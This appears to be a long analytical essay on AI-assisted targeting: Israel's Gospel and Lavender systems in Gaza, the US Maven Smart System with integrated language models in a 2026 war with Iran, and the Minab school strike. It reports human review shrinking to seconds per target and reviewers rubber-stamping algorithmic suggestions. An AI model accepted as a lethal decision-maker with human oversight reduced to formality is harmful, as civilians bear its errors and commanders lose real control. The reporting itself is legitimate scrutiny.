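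The Gospel returns coordinates, which an analyst then vets. Before the war, a senior officer and a military lawyer also had to validate each recommendation before it entered the target bank, the army's store of approved targets. After the 2021 fighting, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank sympathetic to Israel, noted a gap in the training data. The army had kept records of what analysts accepted as targets but had discarded what they examined and rejected, which left few examples of non-targets, such as harmless trenches, for training a model.

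The Gospel also recommends the homes of suspected militants as targets, so its targeting of places overlaps with the targeting of people. The Post's sources said the Gospel uses estimates from other programs.

### Scoring people

Lavender learns from data on known militants and then looks for people who resemble them. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’* that it gives almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise the rating, as can frequent changes of phone or address. The Post's sources said that being named in Hamas files can also raise it. Displaced families also change phones and addresses, so these changes probably became less informative once the bombing began.

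Someone has to decide how high a score makes a person a target. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," a colonel from Unit 8200 said of such a system in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. A lower threshold yields more names and more mistakes. B., a senior officer who used Lavender, told Abraham that his unit attacked at a lower threshold on days when targets ran short, and that the list at times included police officers and civil defence workers. A source who had worked with the data scientists said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry. A model trained on the phone records of civil defence workers will pick out other people with civilian jobs.

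Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinians, most of them junior. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged 90% of them correct. The sources said the army then let officers adopt the list without examining the evidence behind each name.

A 10% error rate applied to the list's peak size of 37,000 gives 3,700 people, but that figure is only indicative. If the sample held 300 names, sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 6.6% to 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The sample also reflects the threshold in force on the day of the check, and that threshold changed, so the error rate may have been different when the list was at its peak.

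The definition of a member matters more. Abraham writes that the checkers tested the sample for "affiliation with Hamas", which also ran Gaza's government. If a fifth of the people they counted as correctly identified were police or civil defence workers, only 72% of the list would be fighters, and nearly 10,400 people would be wrongly listed.

Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so 3,700 false identifications amount to only about one in 600 of those who were not militants. If a lower threshold doubled that rate, it would add another 3,700 non-militants to the list, no matter how few additional militants it identified.

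None of these figures is a death toll. The army did not strike everyone on the list, and when it did strike someone listed, many of the people it killed were relatives and neighbours who had never been on it.

### From a score to a strike

Before the war, a prediction from Lavender needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm it. The Post's sources said the army cut this to one when the war began, and that some soldiers then attacked with none. Abraham's sources said the only check on low-ranking targets was an officer listening to make sure the target was male, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human," apart from being a stamp of approval.

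Officers next entered the name in tracking software such as "Where's Daddy?", which followed thousands of people at once and alerted an officer when a target's phone seemed to be at his family's house. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. B. said the common mistake was that the target had given his phone to a son or brother, in which case a correct score could still lead to the wrong person's death.

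Officers then estimated how many civilians were inside. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), the New York Times investigation, reports that in the usual method, the army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with its pre-war level. Officers assumed that people had left a building at the same rate as they had left its sector. If a quarter of the usual phones in a sector were active, officers would count a house with 16 pre-war residents as holding four people.

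Sixteen people lived in the Malaka family's house in Gaza City before the war. Fifty-two were sheltering there when Israel bombed it on 16 November 2023, aiming at a tunnel, and surviving relatives say at least 42 died. The phone network had failed several hours earlier. The strike may not have involved Lavender or the Gospel, but Israel used the same method to count a building's occupants when it struck people whom Lavender had marked.

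Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war officers were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians alongside a junior militant, and that the army approved killing more than 100 in strikes on some senior commanders. Three of them said the army used only unguided bombs against junior militants, because precise ones were expensive and scarce. An attack might come hours after anyone had last located the target. In November 2023 a strike aimed at a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad came seven hours after the last check, when he was no longer there, and killed two women.

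### The army's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) responded in an April 2024 statement to the Guardian, which the newspaper published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF opened by calling some of the claims "baseless in fact" and others a misunderstanding of its directives and of international law.

The army denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and does not list confirmed operatives who are "eligible to attack". According to the army, its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition. Commanders must then weigh the expected military advantage against the expected civilian harm for each target individually, not by category. The army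 said it does not strike when the harm would be excessive, which it judges by what commanders knew before the strike.

The statement said that any member of an organised armed group is a lawful target, and that Israel's policy had not changed during the war. It described unguided bombs as standard weapons that trained pilots release at computed points, and said that the clear majority of Israel's munitions were precision-guided. It accused Hamas of using civilians as shields, said that exceptional incidents are thoroughly investigated, and rejected "outright" the claim that Israel had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

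Parts of this are compatible with what the officers said. A database can also produce scores, and directives can require a check that some units skip. The denial that any system tries to predict who is a terrorist is harder to accept, because in the 2023 lecture the colonel had described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants.

### What later reporting confirmed

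The loosened rules are now the best-supported part of the story. The Times drew on dozens of military documents and more than 100 interviews. It found that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, even on the lowest-ranking fighters. The army acknowledged to the paper that its rules of engagement had changed, and said its forces had consistently acted within the law.

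Reporting by the Times and the Post partly corroborates the accounts of Lavender. Sixteen soldiers and officials told the Times that it was one of several databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, and six said that the data was sometimes out of date. The Post's sources independently described the scores. Three officers told the Times that in some units, being listed in Lavender was enough to confirm a man as a militant, while other officers said they had to hear him talk about his role in Hamas. According to the Post, vetting took between three minutes and five hours. The 20-second review therefore looks like the practice of some units in the opening weeks. The army says superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. Neither newspaper reported separate confirmation of the 37,000 names or the 90% sample.

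In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on an Israeli military intelligence database of more than 47,000 named Hamas and Islamic Jihad fighters. That May, the database listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, when Gaza's health ministry had counted some 53,000 deaths. On those figures, about 83% of the dead would be civilians. The army said the figures were incorrect. The database probably missed unidentified fighters, though the ministry's count also left out bodies under the rubble. Israeli officials had long disputed the ministry's totals, but in January 2026 they reportedly accepted a toll of around 70,000.

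The documentary *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), named after the army's acronym for collateral damage, revived the dispute in September 2026. Abraham and Szor present it as proof, from the testimony of those responsible, that the killing of civilians was calculated. According to Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026), the army called the film's claim that it had approved a strike expected to kill 500 civilians "completely false" and added that nobody could independently verify the interviewee's service or role. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, objects that the film's witnesses saw only part of the process, in which other people made the decisions, with intelligence and damage estimates as inputs.

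RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody outside the army can fully test the claims about the Gospel and Lavender unless the army opens its systems to inspection.

### The demand for targets

The pace of bombing in 2023 was far above that of earlier wars, as the totals collected by +972 Magazine show.

| Fighting in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
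|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 7 October to 10 November 2023 | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Software cannot explain the whole increase, because the rules changed first. The 20-civilian order came within hours of the Hamas attack, about two weeks before the reported decision to adopt Lavender's list wholesale. On 8 October the high command allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day, and two days later it removed that limit. In the first five days, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets were what the army calls "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings. Sources who had worked on such targets in earlier wars said the purpose was to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. Commanders chose to strike power targets, and many of the other targets came from the pre-war target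 bank.

About 48 hours into the war, Halevi, the chief of staff, told the cabinet that the air force had hit 1,500 targets, and Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets, Netanyahu said, "I don't care about targets," and told him to bring down buildings. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, takes the exchange from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. Analysts also came under pressure, and five officers told the Times that many of them were encouraged to propose a set number of targets a day.

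The bombing also slowed while the software remained available. Israel used nearly 15,000 munitions a month in October and November 2023 and fewer than 2,500 a month from February to May 2024. Over that period, it began to save ammunition and tightened its rules for strikes. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians for a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat to troops. There were also fewer intact homes left to hit.

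The software made one of the new policies workable. The army had decided to treat every member of the armed wings as a target at home, whatever his rank, in keeping with its wider turn towards destroying threats early. That required tens of thousands of names and addresses, which analysts building files one at a time, as they once had, could not have supplied in weeks. Ben Daniel, who calls the war a genocide, an accusation Israel rejects, argues that killing on this scale was possible only with AI. That seems right for the campaign against junior militants in their homes but too strong for the bombing as a whole. Netanyahu's reply to Halevi suggests that without a supply of targets, Israel might have bombed even less discriminately.

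### Were the precautions feasible?

Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, defend the tools as only "a very preliminary" step before more careful work, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). If that work included every feasible check, the use of Lavender probably met the duty of precautions. The accounts of skipped checks therefore matter more legally than the software's design. Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, later told the Post that AI had transformed pace but not, he thought, quality.

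One officer argued that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre. By a rough calculation, if each had worked 12 hours a day, they could have spent an hour reviewing each of 37,000 names in a little over ten days. They had other targets to examine, so the review would probably have taken weeks. A man asleep at home is rarely so dangerous that he must be killed before then. Much of the shortage of time came from the army's own decision to strike so many people so quickly.

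B. offered a better defence when he said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Scores may well be more consistent than angry people's judgments. That is a reason to use them for ranking, but it does not justify dropping the check afterwards, because confirming that a target's voice is male would not show that he is the wrong man.

The 90% average is also a poor guide to any single strike. People with the highest scores may be militants in 99 cases out of 100, while those just above the threshold may be militants in little more than half. Under Additional Protocol I, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. States disagree about how much doubt triggers this rule, but it applies to each individual, and officers who saw only that a name was on the list could not judge how doubtful that person's status was.

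The same duty covers the choice of time and weapon. If the army waited for men to go home because they were easier to find there, and used unguided bombs because they were cheap, it would have to show that less harmful options were not feasible. The 20-civilian limit is more ambiguous, because an army may cap the civilian deaths a mid-ranking officer can approve and still require that officer to weigh each case, which is how Israel describes its procedure. A., who served in a target operations room, said that in practice nobody weighed proportionality. For comparison, the American general Peter Gersten said that in the war against Islamic State the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he had needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

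Critics differ over how far the software itself is at fault. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that concludes Lavender violates humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) argues more narrowly that the army's tools rely on faulty data and rough approximations, and so risk breaching the rules on distinction and precautions. The narrower claim is easier to defend, since a list used only to decide whom to investigate would not by itself harm anyone.

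Ben Daniel objects that the law applies to attacks one at a time and so does not address the combined effect of thousands. That is largely true of proportionality. But adopting a target list with a known error rate is a planning decision, which a court could examine separately under the duty of precautions.

### Investigations and courts

The army's Fact-Finding Assessment Mechanism, a body under the General Staff, gathers material on suspected violations and passes it to the Military Advocate General, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. The Advocate General's office also advises the army on targeting law, and A. said that its international law department had given "sweeping approval" for the high civilian limits. The Advocate General may therefore have to decide whether soldiers committed a crime by following rules that the same office had cleared. After the 2014 war, prosecutors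 charged only three soldiers, all in connection with looting.

As of December 2024, the Times knew of only two officers dismissed by the army over the air campaign, both for the drone strikes that killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers that April. A panel was reviewing hundreds of other strikes, and prosecutors had charged nobody. In August 2025 the British research group Action on Armed Violence counted 52 cases since the start of the war that the army had said it was investigating or would investigate. It found that 46 (88%) had ended without a finding of fault or had no reported outcome. One had led to a prison sentence, for abusing detainees. The group relied on English-language press reports, so it may have missed some decisions.

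None of these published outcomes shows whether a score, a threshold or an occupancy estimate contributed to a death. Investigators may find it hard to tell. The Post's sources said that reports to senior commanders did not distinguish recommendations made by an algorithm from those made by a human source, and eleven officers told the Times that the army rarely tried to count the civilian dead when it reviewed strikes. Without such counts, the army could not learn how often its estimates were wrong.

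International bodies have done little more to examine the software. In April 2024 a group of UN special rapporteurs condemned the reported use of the Gospel and Lavender, according to OECD's *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* (2024), but rapporteurs cannot compel evidence. The Post reported that South Africa's genocide case at the International Court of Justice raises the question of whether software made crucial bombing decisions. The court's 2024 provisional orders did not address that question.

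The International Criminal Court issued warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, in November 2024. The charges centre on starvation and the obstruction of aid. On intentional attacks against civilians, the judges said the prosecutor's material supported findings on only two incidents. Intent would be a further difficulty in a case built on Lavender. An officer who adopts a list that is 90% accurate knows that some people on it are probably civilians, but does not know which ones and does not want to hit them. Prosecutors would have to persuade the judges that accepting a known rate of error amounts to directing attacks at civilians, or prove for each strike that the expected harm was clearly excessive.

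## The Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran

American officials talk far more freely about their targeting software than Israeli officials do, at least about its speed. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the Pentagon named the American part of the campaign Operation Epic Fury. The Maven Smart System helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

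Officials have said less about how often the software is right. Its parent programme, Project Maven, has a classified budget and has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. Much of the public detail comes from Manson's interviews, and Kraus acknowledges that some of her sources may have given her a selective account.

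### From drone footage to a targeting platform

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven in April 2017 because American drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. The idea came from a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, who ran the project until late 2021. One of Cukor's colleagues had paid a startup $120,000 to train a computer-vision model on unclassified drone footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared, which impressed Work.

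The software was first deployed in Somalia at the end of 2017, where special operations troops found it useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some value from it, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed. More than half of the software's detections were still wrong.

In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined strikes in Somalia and found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm. Shabibi also found that harm increased after Maven arrived, but this is harder to interpret because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017 and attacked more often, and the number of strikes that used Maven is still secret.

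Shabibi also recounts an episode from Manson's book. During the October 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had overlooked, but it could not identify who was inside. The ground commander called in an attack on the vehicle. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim.

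Google had supplied some of the early algorithms but declined to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Cukor then turned to the data company Palantir. According to Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), he wanted a kind of Google Earth for war, on which an officer could click a dot and get coordinates to attack. Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System, and in 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys to crises at short notice, began testing it for targeting.

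The corps first used the system on a large scale after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The early algorithms performed poorly with snow and tanks, so companies retrained them overnight. Soon the corps was sending Ukraine the locations of Russian equipment, which it called "points of interest" to avoid the legal implications of the word "target". It sent 267 of them on its busiest day.

A May 2024 contract extended the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The war with Iran sped up its spread. About 50,000 people were using it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

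### What an operator does

The operator starts from a map that combines data from many sources. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used 179 sources in its version in 2024, and CSIS's industry contacts say the number has since grown significantly. Analysts used to consult separate terminals for drone video, radar and intercepted signals, and sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another.

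Detection models search the incoming images and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a military object. Blue boxes mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. The operator can confirm or correct a label.

The operator next nominates a detected object as a target. The nomination goes to a workbench where staff approve or reject candidates and put them in order. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes filtering the candidates down to lawful targets as a separate step in the Army's exercises. The Pentagon's public demonstrations omit this step. In CSIS's description of them, the user picks an object that the AI has detected and then compares weapons.

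To match a weapon to the target, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft, missiles or guns for the strike. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the procedure in March 2026 as "Left click, right click, left click." CSIS does not list expected civilian harm among the constraints for this step, although the same map can show where civilians live.

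The request then goes up the chain of command inside the same software, which shows each person what their role and security clearance allow. Once a commander approves the strike, the system can send the order to the unit that will carry it out.

Drones or satellites then record the result. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the system can go through damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. This is convenient but risky because the earliest reports are the least precise.

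### How often the detections are right

The best-known accuracy figures date from February 2024, when Bloomberg reported that analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. The software did worse outside deserts, which dominated its training data. The models used in 2026 are probably much better, since the government has spent heavily on labelled images, but the Pentagon has released no comparable figures for them.

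The old numbers still show how much accuracy depends on the person checking. Suppose a model makes 1,000 detections and 600 are right. An analyst who judges each one correctly 84% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the model's, will pass 504 of the right detections and 64 of the wrong ones, so about 11% of what gets through is wrong. If the analyst accepts everything, 40% is wrong.

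Now suppose the model improves until 90% of its detections are right. If the analyst checks them as carefully as before, the share of errors falls to about 2%. But if the analyst comes to trust the model and accepts every detection, the share of errors is 10%, hardly better than when the analyst carefully checked the much worse model's detections.

### What the language model did

Large language models were a late addition to Maven. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks, and CSIS says Claude provided the system's language functions in the Iran war. Users can ask it questions in ordinary English, give it documents to analyse and build assistants for particular tasks.

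Accounts of what the AI did in Iran differ. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal passage that listed "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". According to The Decoder, The Washington Post reported that Maven with Claude had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Manson told Bateman that the language models were speeding up the steps that lead to a decision, not finding targets through computer vision.

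These accounts are compatible if one program finds a launcher in a photograph and another combines that detection with written intelligence to put the launcher on a list. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson about a similar use, saying that language models could take in thousands of detections and look for patterns over time. Such a model may well influence whether an officer looks at the launcher, even though it did not detect the launcher in the photograph.

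The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, cites reports that the Pentagon was also using AI to evaluate whether attacks were legal. A lawyer might reasonably use a model to find the relevant rule, but it would be much more worrying if the model's answer replaced the lawyer's. It is unclear from public reporting which of these happened. There is no public report that Claude approved a target or released a weapon.

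Hours before the first strikes, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, after Anthropic refused to drop restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Central Command used it anyway, because removing it would take months. By June the system also included other models. Stanley said in a sworn statement that a "Grok Gov Model" from Elon Musk's company xAI was already operating within Maven. Palantir's chief technology officer has also named OpenAI models and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron.

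In the passages quoted by eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*, Stanley said that Maven enabled strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours, and separately praised the efficiency Grok brought. He did not say in those passages that Grok was running during the 96 hours, so headlines crediting it with 2,000 strikes go further than his testimony. The government also had a reason to stress Grok's importance. It filed his statement to oppose an environmental lawsuit over the power supply for xAI's data centres, according to Oman Observer's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*.

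Language models may have contributed less to the number of targets on the first day than the coverage implied. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. On those figures, the older version could have handled the first day's targets.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted evidence for Maven's efficiency comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps finds practice targets and fires at them. In the first live test, in 2020, the targeting process took 743 minutes. Probasco, who interviewed participants and watched one event, reports that the corps later used about 20 staff to match the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq with more than 2,000. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) dates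 the achievement to 2022.

The comparison is good evidence that software can replace a great deal of copying, telephoning and searching, but weaker evidence that it can replace judgement. The 2003 cell was fighting a war, while the corps was shooting at practice targets, and neither publication gives the two groups' error rates. The 20 also had help from at least 21 companies, which worked on the system in 90-day cycles. When a change in the weather made an algorithm less reliable, soldiers could ask the developers to fix it.

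Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to reject a target. One senior targeting officer estimated in 2024 that he could get through 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it.

### The tempo of Operation Epic Fury

Officials and reporters have given running totals for the war. Stanley gave the figure for the first 96 hours in a sworn statement, whose authenticity Task & Purpose confirmed. Manson gave the ten-day total from memory, and Klare took the last total from a White House tally of 8 April.

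| Period from 28 February 2026 | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First 96 hours | 2,000 | 500 |
| First 10 days | about 6,000 | 600 |
| First 38 days | more than 13,000 | 342 |

The figures may not all count the same thing, since otherwise the pace would have had to rise after the fourth day. The daily average over the whole period was lower than Israel's average of 429 in the first five weeks in Gaza, but the first day's total was more than twice Israel's average.

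Maven was only partly responsible for that day's results, because software can match a thousand targets to weapons only if both are available. Intelligence staff had prepared many of the targets years earlier. These were fixed sites, such as bases and air defences. The United States had also spent weeks moving ships and aircraft into the region.

### Speed and the reasons for attacking

The Pentagon had made speed a policy before the war. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026 on making the armed forces "AI-first", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than deploying AI with imperfect alignment. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

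Speed is especially valuable to the side that attacks first. In the opening hours, launchers and commanders are more likely to be at their recorded locations, and destroying them then reduces the enemy's ability to retaliate. A force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day can therefore promise its political leaders a more complete first strike. No public evidence shows that Maven's capacity influenced the decision to attack Iran, but that capacity removed one practical objection to attacking.

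Trump said the aim was to eliminate "imminent threats" from the Iranian government. He also promised to destroy Iran's missiles and navy and prevent it from obtaining a nuclear weapon, and he urged Iranians to take over their government. Two days later Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the administration had known that Israel was about to attack and had expected Iran to retaliate against American forces, so the United States had struck first to limit casualties.

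Rubio's account is the better argument on imminence, because it identifies an attack that was likely within days. It is weaker on necessity, because the danger he described depended on an attack by an ally, which Washington might have prevented or at least tried to delay. If Israel's attack was unlawful, an Iranian response could have been self-defence, and a state cannot claim self-defence against that. The American legal case on this point therefore depends largely on Israel's.

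The administration's lawyers also argued that the United States was defending Israel at its request, and that both countries were already in an armed conflict with Iran. Israel had made a similar argument about its June 2025 strikes, but by February 2026 that fighting had been over for eight months. Supporters could also reuse the "last window of opportunity" argument from the 2025 war, since inspectors still could not locate Iran's highly enriched uranium. But American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva on 26 February and planned more talks, so diplomacy had not obviously run out.

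The evidence of an imminent Iranian attack is thin. Officials told congressional staff in a closed briefing that they had no intelligence of an Iranian plan to attack US forces first, Reuters reported. Joe Kent, who headed the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned in March and wrote that Iran had posed no imminent threat. The White House said Trump had strong evidence that Iran was going to strike first, but did not publish it. More than 100 international law experts in the United States signed a letter in April calling the attack on Iran a violation of the UN Charter. On the public record, the experts have the stronger case, even if one accepts that a state may use force before it is attacked.

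The choice of targets also looks more like threat suppression than pre-emption. The White House tally included 1,450 sites in Iran's industrial base. An arms factory can be a lawful target once a war has begun, but bombing it does little to stop an attack expected within days. No official has publicly said that Maven detected preparations for such an attack, and the software has been praised for what it did after leaders decided on war.

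### How much time a reviewer had

The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets in Iran or how long they took. If a cell of 20, as in the exercise, had worked for 24 hours to review the first day's 1,000 targets, with one reviewer per target, they would have had an average of about 29 minutes for each. At the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, the same cell would have 72 seconds per target.

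Each target would get 29 minutes only if all 20 people worked the full 24 hours. With two 12-hour shifts of ten, the time falls to a little over 14 minutes. Earlier preparation would leave more time for new targets. If 800 of the targets came from existing files and took five minutes each to confirm, 20 people working around the clock would have about two hours for each of the 200 new ones. That would be a sensible way to divide the work if the existing files were sound, but five minutes may not be enough to find out that a building's use has changed. Investigators' early account of the strike on a school in Minab points to out-of-date intelligence of this kind.

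Commanders answer that most of the speed comes from automating work that never required judgement. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command until 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff left a lot of information unexamined because they had too few analysts. Cukor has said that people once spent 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. If a target took 100 minutes at that ratio, software that cut assembly from 97 minutes to seven would make the staff ten times as fast and still leave three minutes for analysis.

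This is a good reply to anyone who treats speed itself as proof of carelessness, but at 72 seconds a target there is no longer time for those three minutes. It also depends on whether commanders use the time they save to think more about each target or to strike more targets. The Pentagon's public boasts have been about the number of targets.

Cooper has said humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Critics mostly accept that a person gives the order, but doubt that this person is still making a decision. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, told The National that approval could become "a mere formality" as people come to rely on the machine. Kraus quotes an officer in Manson's book who described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, which campaigns on the social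 effects of AI, calls speed "a cover for indiscriminate targeting".

Khlaaf's charge is too sweeping on the present evidence, since nobody outside the military knows the error rates in Iran. Her stronger point, from interview remarks published by the AI Now Institute, is that militaries chain together algorithms that each have their own flaws. If five steps in a row are each right 95% of the time and no later step corrects an earlier one, the whole chain is right only about 77% of the time. Human reviewers are supposed to catch the errors, but they become less likely to do so as the time for each target shrinks.

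Some of Maven's leaders expect the human role to keep shrinking. According to Inside Story, Cukor began with the conditions that people would make the final targeting decisions and that the laws of war would apply to AI as to any other method of fighting. General Chris Donahue, who expanded the system's use while he led the 18th Airborne Corps, later told Manson that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

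The Pentagon has released neither the share of Maven's suggestions that reviewers rejected in Iran nor the model's error rate. It could answer some of the critics by publishing the rejection rate, which would not reveal how Maven works. If that rate was well below the error rate, reviewers were probably approving mistaken suggestions.

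## The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility or published its inquiry, so most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

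The Associated Press (AP) reconstructed the morning from video, satellite images and interviews in a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. When staff heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40, they telephoned parents to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closed. One father picked up his son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own father was on his way. The first father heard the explosions about ten minutes after leaving. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March, estimates that between 170 and 264 pupils were still at the school.

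AP analysed satellite images and found damage to at least five buildings in the compound, but could not establish how many munitions hit the school itself. UN investigators later identified the weapons as Tomahawk cruise missiles. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, President Trump, who at first blamed Iran, suggested that Iran had Tomahawks too, though it is not known to have any.

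### The death toll

Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet, so no independent group could count the dead at the site. Four death tolls can be traced to a source. AP reported three of them, and Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, gives the fourth, which came from the prosecutor.

| Who counted | Killed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors at the local hospital | at least 108 | Bodies received by the end of the first day, which the doctors thought an undercount |
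| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | Includes 120 pupils and 26 teachers |
| Airwars, a research group in London | 157 to 168 | 157 people identified by name, 123 of them children |
| Iranian state media | 168 | No public list of names; the first reports said about 150 |

The Airwars figure is the most reliable because it is based on names that the group spent months checking against open sources. The blast left many remains unrecognisable, so the true number could well be somewhat higher than 157. Iran's government used its own figure as a slogan, and the country's footballers arrived at the World Cup wearing "#168" pins, but that number is still within Airwars' range.

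Some higher figures date from March, before Airwars had finished its work. Just Security wrote of at least 165 dead, and a summary of a statement by Human Rights Watch (2026) gives at least 175. The UN investigators' total of 178 civilian deaths combines 156 in Minab with 22 in Lamerd, where a strike hit a sports centre on the same day. Central Command denies carrying out the Lamerd strike.

### How the school stayed on the target list

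The building had once been part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard, which operates alongside Iran's regular army. AP found that Iran had fenced it off and turned it into a school more than a decade before the war. Some pupils were the children of Guard officers and others came from local families. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which summarises a September Bloomberg investigation, reports that satellite images showed walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings.

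Accounts differ on how separate the school and the base were. AP places them inside the same walled compound, while *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is “complex”* (2026), a post on a Duke University site, describes the school as being on an active cruise missile base. The school's location put its pupils at risk from any attack on the base, but it did not make the school a lawful target.

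In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the building had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that the tool was not linked to the official target database. A US official similarly told AP that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years ago, but that the discovery did not spread far enough among intelligence and military staffs. Maven had no part in this step because the Army had not yet begun testing the Maven Smart System.

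The database therefore still listed the building as a military site. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs it, has been trying to replace it with an automated system called MARS but is years behind schedule. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times but that nobody updated the entry. When asked about the flaws, the agency replied in general terms that its analysts work thoroughly.

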